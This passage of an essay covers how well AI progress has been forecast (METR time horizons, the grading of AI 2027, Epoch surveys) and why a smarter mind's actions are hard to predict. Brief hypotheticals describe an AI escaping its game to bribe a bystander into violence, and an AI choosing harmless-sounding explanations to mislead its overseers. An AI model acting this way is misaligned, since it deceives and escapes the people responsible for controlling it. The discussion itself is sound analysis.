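| Assumed doubling time | Forecast growth in 24 months | Forecast too low after 24 months by a factor of | Months until it is too low by a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 1.3 | 63 |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 1.6 | 36 |
| 1 month | 17-million-fold | 6.3 | 9 |

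In every row, the forecast is off by a factor of two after nine of the assumed doublings. A planner who can tolerate an error of up to that size can therefore forecast nine doublings ahead, which is a shorter time when growth is faster. If the growth rate is itself rising, as it might in a self-improvement loop, that time is shorter still.

Faster growth makes it harder to forecast how capable AI will be in two years, but easier to forecast when it will reach a given level, as long as the trend holds. Growing 64-fold takes six doublings, which is 42 months at the slower rate and 24 at the faster one. The same 10% error would put the date out by about four months in the first case and a little over two in the second.

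One influential forecast failed because of a single growth rate. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when companies could afford to train an AI that could transform the economy. According to the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of about 4, and 200% a year to a factor of 243. She had based her figure mainly on research on an image-recognition task where the easy gains had already been made, and had said it was the estimate she was least sure of.

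### Dates for the singularity itself

Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was. One miss is weak evidence against a forecast that uncertain, but other people made the same mistake. Vinge mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and gave a window of 2005 to 2030 so that his own date could not keep moving. Nobody created superhuman intelligence before 2005, so he was right about the early end, and the late end is still four years away. He also said, more loosely, that people would have the means within thirty years, and that period ended in 2023.

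Vinge did rather better at forecasting how AI would develop. In his 1998 replies, he said he would bet against a singularity if programmers went on engineering large systems whose every step was determined. If they turned to nondeterministic methods closer to biology, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts that neural networks, which learn from examples and are loosely modelled on the brain, were a fringe interest until about 2012, fourteen years after Vinge wrote, and then took over the field.

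Bold predictions about a single year have also failed. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as mostly false. A programmer predicted that his company would have human-level AI by the end of that year and offered to bet on it, and the paper rates that prediction as false.

### Forecasts that someone has graded

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small group, the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month story in which companies automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence around the end of 2027. The story includes many numbers, so the group could later check its predictions against events. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story. The group had predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench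 Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. The story put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most.

The 65% figure counts every category of prediction equally. If every prediction counts equally instead, the average is 75% and the median 84%. Progress in coding time horizons was slightly ahead of the central path of the forecasters' model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve they had published. The two comparisons differ because the published curve contained an error.

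In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, after dropping some of the older predictions. The worst miss was public attention to AI, where the survey the group had chosen showed no progress. The group had also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by then, but as far as the group knew, this had not happened.

Their near-term forecasts were therefore wrong by a moderate factor, and mostly too fast. A larger group made different mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the results for 2025 with the predictions of 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These are the median forecasts for the four tests scored in percent:

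| Test | What it measures | Median forecast | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 88 | 80.9 |
| Cybench | Computer security contests | 62 | 82 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60 | 72.6 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40 | 40.7 |

### Why totals are easier than particular abilities

The four forecasts average 62.5 and the results average about 69, an error of about 6.5 points. The individual forecasts missed by about 10 points on average. The error of an average can never be larger than the average error of its parts, and it is smaller whenever some forecasts are too high and others too low. Averaging reduces the error only modestly here because three of the four tests came out above the forecast.

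Training loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next word, averaged over a vast amount of text on all sorts of subjects. It falls quite smoothly as companies add computing power and data. A particular ability can change much more abruptly, because it may depend on several things going right at once. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will finish the whole task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore take the model from usually failing the task to usually succeeding.

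A recent forecast of one AI ability missed by years. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to predict how long a task AI systems could do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that task length could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can probably already manage tasks of 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. That estimate is rough because Astra is near the limit of what the test can measure.

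Forecasts of totals can still be wrong if they assume the wrong growth rate. The forecasters in Epoch AI's comparison expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of 16 billion dollars by the end of 2025, but it was 30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. Adding the three companies together could not cancel out the errors, because all three forecasts were likely to be too low for the same reason.

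### When the tests run out of range

METR's time horizon was supposed to give forecasters one long trend to extend, but METR's estimates of past progress changed when it added longer tasks in January 2026. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and measuring better models required longer ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shortens the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, lowers the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raises the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

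The newest models soon reached the limits of the longer task set too. According to METR's figures, reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so the upper bound went from about four times the lower bound to more than eleven times.

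The choice of success rate also affects the apparent speed of progress. Between those two models, the horizon at 50% success more than doubled, while the horizon at 80% success rose by less than half, from about 49 minutes to about 70. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that as the models master the tasks, results depend more on such choices. Correcting one modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

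The unit of measurement is also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally difficult for AI. A system's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. By the arithmetic above, a 10% error in a 4-month doubling time makes a two-year forecast wrong by a factor of only 1.6. ErnestScribbler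 could not test whether more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

In November 2026, METR extended its tests again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster who extended the old trend would have had no warning of this, because a computer could mark the old tasks.

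### How far apart the forecasts are now

Two assessments from November 2026 disagree about whether AI progress is ahead of or behind forecasts. METR had studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He also reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

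Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined the work AI systems do inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had published nothing as detailed.

Both findings could be correct. METR's figure rests largely on test scores, through the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Naam's concerns messy office work. Systems might improve twice as fast on tests while the messiness of ordinary work limits how much of it they can finish. Neither number measures the speed of AI progress in general.

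Forecasts of particular milestones are much further apart. The AI Futures Project tries to predict when the "automated coder" will arrive, an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it for that work. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 after a single quarter.

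The group's simplest model shows why such dates change easily. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate until the speedup reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's inputs are a speedup of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20, so the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. But the AI Futures Project also cites a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of 4, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. With the other inputs unchanged, starting from 4 gives about 13 months and starting from 1.04 gives about 44. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers now therefore shifts the forecast by about two and a half years.

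The group is somewhat reassured that two other methods, based on time horizons and on revenue, gave similar dates. It admits that its members may have subconsciously picked inputs to suit their existing views. One member, who thought the model overconfident, gives a 20% chance that the automated coder will not exist by January 2035. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible, so a law or a voluntary pause could delay the milestone even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

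### Past the first superhuman mind

People still direct AI research in all the years these forecasts cover, and Vinge placed his wall after the arrival of minds greater than ours, so forecasters' successes up to 2026 don't count against it. The wrong dates given by Good and others don't count in its favour either, because knowing when something will happen is different from knowing what will follow. Transpolitica gives the example of a nuclear bomb wired to the decay of a radioactive atom, where everyone can foresee the damage even though nobody can say when the bomb will explode.

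Forecasting test scores well over one year doesn't show who is right about the longer run. In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 forecast the scores about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups disagreed about what high scores would lead to, which the scores themselves can't settle.

So far, the approach to superintelligence has looked more like Hanson's fog than a wall. Forecasters have predicted a year ahead fairly well on some tests and badly on public opinion, and their dates for the automated coder span a decade or more. If greater minds only made the same trends run faster, forecasters could not see as far ahead, and nine doublings might take nine months. But that assumes people would still be tracking the right quantity. Alexander Chislenko, also commenting in the 1998 debate, observed that people pay most attention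 to whatever is about to peak. They had watched population, then energy use, then computer memory and speed. Vinge agreed, but thought the link between computing power and superhuman intelligence gave a separate reason to watch hardware. Minds with other methods could make today's measures irrelevant.

Even then, people might know the possible outcomes without knowing which to expect. Transpolitica quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1873 about a rock balanced on a ridge between two valleys. A push too small to measure decides which way it falls, so nobody can predict which valley it will land in, though a map would show both. If the world after superintelligence depends on small early choices, such as the aims that designers give the first machines, forecasters may be in a similar position. Despite the wall, Vinge saw value in speculating about what superhuman minds might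 be like, and told Hanson that doing so would be a matter of life and death if the takeoff was gradual.

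## Why a smarter mind's actions are hard to predict

Early in his career Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee that becomes far cleverer through a link to a computer. He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same link. He once tried something similar, and the magazine editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge later wrote that writers face this problem whenever they consider an intelligence greater than their own.

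A novelist can't give a character an idea that she is unable to have herself. She can still make the character seem smarter than herself, by spending a week on a reply that the character gives at once, or by deciding who the murderer is before the detective starts work.

AI researchers have turned this rule about fiction into one about prediction, which they call Vinge's principle. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play at least as well as Deep Blue, by making the moves they predicted. Nobody on the IBM team could play that well, so nobody on the team could have predicted all its moves, even though they had built it. They could still be confident that it would play to win.

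A less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. It can predict the stronger agent's moves fairly well and still play much worse, because any wrong guess might be a blunder that loses the game. For example, someone with a 90% chance of guessing each of Deep Blue's moves would foresee all forty moves of a game only about 1.5% of the time.

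### A proof by contradiction

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has tried to turn the principle into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its goals. His proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
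2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Someone who makes the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Step 1 has to mean that a person can predict every decision the machine makes, because predicting a few of them would not make anyone as smart as the machine. The proof therefore shows only that there is at least one decision the person can't predict, and they might still be right about all the others.

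Step 3 assumes that intelligence consists entirely of the decisions produced, however someone arrives at them. But even a child who barely knows the rules of chess can predict a chess program's moves by running a copy of it with the same position and settings. Arbital's version of the principle avoids this problem by excluding help from machines. One commenter objected that people could in theory do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true, but Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, and a person who took a minute over each would need about 380 years to do one second of its calculations.

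A forecaster would find it harder to run a copy of a superintelligence than a copy of a chess program. The copy would need the same information about the world as the original, or it might decide differently. The forecaster would also have to keep a second superintelligence under control.

Some of a smarter mind's decisions are easy to predict without a copy of that mind. When a chess grandmaster is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it with certainty.

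Checking a solution can also be much easier than finding one. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 does. So a person who couldn't predict a machine's answer may still be able to judge it. If someone gives them a short list that includes the right answer, they can even predict it by checking each option.

Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict a superintelligence better than chance. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a later survey of impossibility proofs, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) class his own unpredictability proof as less than rigorous because it depends on a definition of superhuman intelligence that it never states. They add that the proof leaves room for imperfect predictions that are precise enough, and ask how much predictability would be sufficient.

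In the 2019 paper, Yampolskiy also proposes a rule of thumb that a system's actions are surprising in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the system and the person trying to predict it. He gives no measurements to support this. He concludes that unpredictability makes 100% safe AI permanently impossible, which follows only if safety requires people to foresee every action. Safety clearly doesn't require this for a machine that can only play chess, since its moves can't hurt anyone.

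### Limits that apply to stupid programs too

Yampolskiy relates his argument to two older ideas from computer science, neither of which is about intelligence.

According to Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no method can correctly tell for every program whether it will ever print the word "yes". The same is true of any other behaviour that some programs show and others don't. The reason is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop running. Suppose someone had a perfect detector for programs that print "yes". To find out whether some other program ever stops, they could switch off its printing, add a final instruction to print "yes", and run the detector on the result. The altered program would print "yes" only if the original one stops, so the detector could tell for every program whether it stops, which Turing proved impossible.

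The theorem therefore rules out a universal checker that could determine whether any given AI system would ever do harm. People can still understand particular programs. A program whose only instruction is to print "no" will never print "yes", and designers can choose to build systems that they know how to check. The theorem also concerns what a program will ever do, with no time limit. Anyone can find out whether a program prints "yes" in its first million steps by running it for a million steps.

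Sometimes the only way to predict the result of a process may be to go through its steps. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram calls such a process computationally irreducible. An astronomer can calculate an eclipse a century ahead without working out where the moon will be on every day in between, but some very short programs seem to have no such shortcut. For example, one program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, 27 takes 111 and 28 takes 18, and nothing obvious about 27 suggests that it will take so many more. This program illustrates the idea but has not been proven irreducible.

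Irreducibility makes a copy less useful for forecasting. If the copy has to go through the same steps as the original, it will produce a result before the original acts only if it runs on a faster computer or someone delays the original.

Neither idea explains why a smarter mind in particular should be hard to predict. The halving and tripling program has no intelligence, and Rice's theorem applies even to the software in a washing machine. Another of Yampolskiy's proofs is meant to show that people cannot control a superintelligence, but Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly point out that it holds for any sufficiently complex agent, including a human.

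A process may also be irreducible in detail but predictable in outline. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. The physicists built coarser automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of irreducible ones without the small details.

Prediction can also fail between equals, because each side reacts to the other. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a result that nobody can predict what perfectly rational players will do in games where they are unsure what their opponents stand to gain, because each player's decisions influence the other's. Further assumptions can make the players predictable again. Trying to outguess a friend at rock, paper, scissors is a similar but simpler problem. A machine that learned what people had predicted about it could do something else, even if it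 were no smarter than they were.

### Room for surprise

A more intelligent agent may have options that people have not thought of. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends as much on the domain as on the agent.

In noughts and crosses, there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and many of these are rotations or reflections of one another. An ordinary adult can learn never to lose, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw. Chess has too many possible games for anyone to learn it this completely, and a novice cannot imagine everything that a strong chess program might do on the board. But the novice knows that the program won't reach out and knock the pieces over, so the program is uncontainable only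 within the game.

Yudkowsky warns that people can contain a perfect player of noughts and crosses only if it can do nothing else. He imagines a machine that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander 20,000 dollars to punch its opponent in the face. The example is far-fetched, but it shows a weakness in the argument from forced moves. Nobody has a list of every possible move outside the game, as the rules of chess provide for replies to a check.

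In some cases people could not recognise a winning strategy when shown it. Yudkowsky calls this strong uncontainability and gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls. But they couldn't tell from a drawing of an air conditioner that it would work, because they don't know the physics behind it, though they could find out by switching one on. Checking a strategy is therefore easier than finding one only for someone who knows the relevant facts or can safely try it out.

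A smarter mind has much less room to surprise us in some domains than in others. Chemists understand chemical reactions well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is much less well understood. Yampolskiy quotes an argument from Arbital that people should expect strong uncontainability in this domain, because the mind is complicated, much about it is unknown, and the ways already discovered to exploit it often seemed very surprising. Vinge's prisoner takes advantage of this by using advice to escape, which his captors might not have considered when they chose the locks.

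Yampolskiy also quotes a historical argument that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both were human, and that it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the true laws of the universe. This is a good reason to expect surprises, but it isn't really evidence about intelligence, because people in the twentieth century had much the same brains as people in the tenth and a thousand more years of discoveries to draw on.

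A system can also be unpredictable while being less capable than a person. It may search possibilities that people find hard to explore and come up with something strange that works no better than what they would have done. Yudkowsky thinks most stories about algorithms doing surprising things can be understood this way. A surprising action alone therefore doesn't show that a machine is smarter than the people watching it.

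### Goldfish

Vinge sometimes made a much stronger claim than the principle named after him. In *Singular Visionary*, a Wired interview that Elon University dates to 1995, he said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. His favourite comparison was that people would be to posthumans, the greater minds that come after them, as goldfish are to people. Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reproduces a 2008 interview in which Vinge said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

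Deep Blue's programmers did not know its next move, but they knew what chess was and what the machine was trying to do. A goldfish watching an interview doesn't know what a question is, and people might similarly lack the concepts to understand what a much smarter mind is doing.

In his 1998 comment, Hanson objected that the comparison puts all minds on a single scale and assumes that none can understand another much further up. He thought goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. He saw a sharp dividing line in humans' general language, which lets them express and pass on a huge range of ideas. He wrote that even some very stupid computer programs can understand almost anything explained to them in enough detail. He admitted that the best account of new kinds of mind might need concepts nobody has developed yet, but saw no reason why people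 couldn't develop them or have them explained. Groups of people already understand things and run systems that no single member could.

Hanson's argument is persuasive about what people could understand in principle, but weaker about what they could understand in time to act on it. A person with a pencil can in principle do every calculation that Deep Blue did, but the 380 years show that this may be too slow to be useful. His argument also concerns the general nature of other minds, not their next action. Meteorologists understand thunderstorms well but can't predict which tree the lightning will hit. So Hanson could be entirely right about goldfish without casting doubt on Vinge's principle.

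Bostrom, commenting in the same discussion, distinguished two more meanings of "incomprehensible". Even if people knew that posthumans were going to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, people might be unable to work out what physical arrangement would achieve this, and unable to imagine how it would feel. He accepted that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people in the second sense as people are to goldfish. But he thought unenhanced humans could still usefully predict many aspects of how posthumans would behave and think.

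Vinge replied to Hanson that people might partly understand a superhuman mind. He noted that the self-aware part of a human mind is probably a small part of the whole. Similarly, the decision-making part of a superhuman mind might be not much deeper than a person, with a vastly more complicated organisation underneath that supplies extraordinarily good "intuition". If Vinge is right, people might be able to talk to such a creature and understand why it chose one plan over another without knowing where the plans came from, and the creature might not know either.

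Vinge also suggested possibilities that fit the goldfish comparison better. Replying to Michael Nielsen, he wrote that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature. A 1996 essay he attached to his replies describes a network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, in which minds join to work on a hard problem and later split into smaller ones. This makes an agent's actions difficult to predict in a new way, because by tomorrow it may have become three agents or part of a larger one. But Vinge explained all this in ordinary English, using bacteria and corporations as models, which rather supports Hanson.

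Vinge never settled on one version of the claim. In the notes for his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he described what comes after the singularity only as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier technological advances. In the 2008 interview, he again described himself as more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people.

### Move 37 and the grandmasters

No posthuman exists to study, but superhuman game-playing programs have been beating people since the 1990s. The best-known surprise came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. Experts could see afterwards that the move was very strong, so they could understand it even though they hadn't predicted it. AlphaGo also failed to predict Lee, the weaker player, who won the fourth game with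 the help of a move to which the program had given a very low probability.

DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts in its network. Two minds that learn the same game separately may therefore end up with much in common.

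A later study looked for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. In an early version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) warned that the knowledge inside such systems is often hard to extract and may be hard to understand. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they report trying to find some of it and teach it to people.

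The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that its network produces as it evaluates a position. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences that it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction that was consistently stronger along the preferred sequence, since this might represent the reason for the plan. Two tests then reduced the number of candidates:

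- *Can another program learn it?* The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on examples and tested it on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- *Is it new to people?* They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games described the concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games did. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

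Of every thousand candidates, about 17 would survive both tests.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. They attempted a set of puzzles without help, saw AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

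| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so these scores also measure how well some of the best human players could predict a superhuman one. The players were right a quarter of the time, and after a short period of teaching they were still wrong more than half the time. The researchers chose difficult positions, in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so the champions would presumably do much better over a whole game.

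One puzzle shows how a player can miss a move and understand it later. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster wanted. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a poor exchange, and come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the sacrifice would have lost. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces. The grandmasters called its ideas "clever" and "not natural".

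The experiment, which Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept, is good evidence that people can learn from a mind that outplays them, but it was very small. No comparison group tried both sets of puzzles without teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles in the second set, or from players learning to look for odd moves in general.

The study also cannot settle the argument about goldfish. The researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn from examples, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human players. The pupils were already near the limit of human chess skill and had known the rules since childhood. Vinge's strong superhumanity would be much further from its pupils than AlphaZero was from these players.

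Researchers could also trust what they learned from AlphaZero, because they could read its intended moves directly from its calculations. Brcic and Yampolskiy consider a machine that explains itself and gains by misleading people. An explanation short enough for a person to follow has to leave out most of the computation, and several different explanations will fit the same decision. The machine could pick the one that sounded most harmless, and it could mislead its listeners more the better it understood them.

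## What stays predictable about a smarter mind

Someone who can't trust a machine's account of its next move may still be able to predict where its moves will lead. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could expect it to beat almost anyone at chess. AI alignment researchers use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure of a smarter agent's next action but confident of the result it will reach.

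In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he can predict before he gets into the car that they will arrive at the airport. For this he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the roads, but not which part of the city they are starting from.

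Most forecasts start from the present and calculate forward. An astronomer who wants to know where the planets will be in a thousand years starts from where they are now, and an early mistake makes every later step wrong. The forecast about the friend still holds after a wrong guess about one turn, because the friend will take another road if one is closed.

### RandomBlue

Suppose an amateur playing Deep Blue writes down a probability for each of its legal moves before it plays. If Deep Blue is White, it has 20 legal first moves, so an amateur with no idea which it will choose could give each one 5%.

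Now suppose she also plays against a second machine, RandomBlue, which draws its moves at random from her own forecast of what Deep Blue would do. If she gives a knight move a 30% chance, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. Before any turn, she has the same forecast for both machines, yet she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

A simplified game shows why. Every position offers three possible moves, and only one avoids defeat. The amateur gives one move 60%, another 30% and the last 10%. Her forecasts are well calibrated, so the moves she gives 60% are right 60% of the time, and the same holds for the other two percentages. Deep Blue always finds the right move, but RandomBlue finds it only when its draw matches, which happens 46% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1). After ten such positions, Deep Blue is still in the game, while RandomBlue has about a 1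 in 2,400 chance of having survived.

The amateur's 30% for a Deep Blue move reflects her own ignorance about which move is best, while her 30% for a RandomBlue move is the chance that a lottery picks it, regardless of whether it is a good move. If Deep Blue plays a move that she gave 10%, she has probably overlooked something and her position is worse than she thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A player who could calculate every line to the end would see no difference between the machines, because she would give Deep Blue's actual move 100% and RandomBlue would then have to play it too.

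One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that people can't predict a pinball's path but know it will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that the probabilities of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will go, but the probabilities of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to work out that he will win. RandomBlue shows this, because it picks its moves at random with those same probabilities and loses.

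Another objection is that a thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, although nobody can say when the heating will come on. The comparison is fair, because even a simple system can produce a predictable result if it keeps correcting its course towards a target. More intelligence lets a system deal with more kinds of obstacles, whereas a thermostat can only run the boiler if a window is open in January.

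### How confident to be

Chess players have a formula for how confident to be about a result. Each player has an Elo rating, calculated from past games, and if the opponent's rating is d points higher, the weaker player's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Rating gap (points) | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.24 |
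| 400 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.01 |

At a gap of 800 points, 10^(d/400) is 100 and the weaker player's expected score is 1/101. Over a hundred games, the weaker player would score about one point, perhaps from one win or two draws. The result gets easier to predict as the gap widens, even though the weaker player probably understands less of what the opponent is doing. The formula uses no information about openings or style of play.

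A forecast from a rating needs a record of past games with fixed rules, and players who are trying to win. If Deep Blue's programmers had set it to get itself checkmated as quickly as possible, it would have been just as skilled, but the forecast from its rating would have been badly wrong. Nobody has a rating for running a country, and a new kind of mind would have no record at all.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a weaker forecast that needs no rating. It calls an agent efficient if nobody can predict its mistakes, though it may still make some. If the amateur notices a winning sacrifice for an efficient opponent, she should expect it to play that move or one at least as good. She can therefore be confident that it will do at least as well as the best plan she can think of for it, but she can't put a limit on how much better it will do. An agent that was efficient compared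 with all of humanity could use any tactic that any person could think of.

### Finding out what it wants

These forecasts depend on knowing what the agent is trying to do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described three ways people might predict the behaviour of a machine far more intelligent than themselves. They might know what its designers wanted, they might know which person's values it inherited, or they might expect it to pursue means that are useful for almost any goal.

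If designers succeed in giving a machine a goal, anyone who knows the goal can predict that the machine will pursue it, and that a more capable machine will pursue it more successfully. People could make this forecast before the machine existed, from what they knew about who would build it.

Bostrom had developed this thought much further in his 1998 comment on Vinge. A superintelligence would have advanced technology, which would greatly help it make the world fit its values, and those values would come from the people who created it. People could therefore forecast the world after a singularity by listing the values that the most influential people were likely to hold at the time and working out which state of the world would maximise what each value favours. Bostrom expected the world to settle into one of these states. He called this the track hypothesis because events, once on a track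 towards one of these states, would follow it to the end.

On this view, the long-run future may be easier to predict than the next few decades. The forecaster needs to know only which value will prevail, not which inventions come first or who quarrels with whom. But if the list has ten plausible values on it, the hypothesis allows ten very different futures and offers little basis for choosing between them. It also assumes that one value will prevail, but several superintelligences with different values might have to share the world.

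The hypothesis also requires that designers get what they intend. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. (The claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal is known as the orthogonality thesis.) He acknowledged that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody had intended, but in 1998 he discussed this only briefly, as the result of a serious mistake. In his 2014 book, he spends several chapters on how easily designers could make that mistake.

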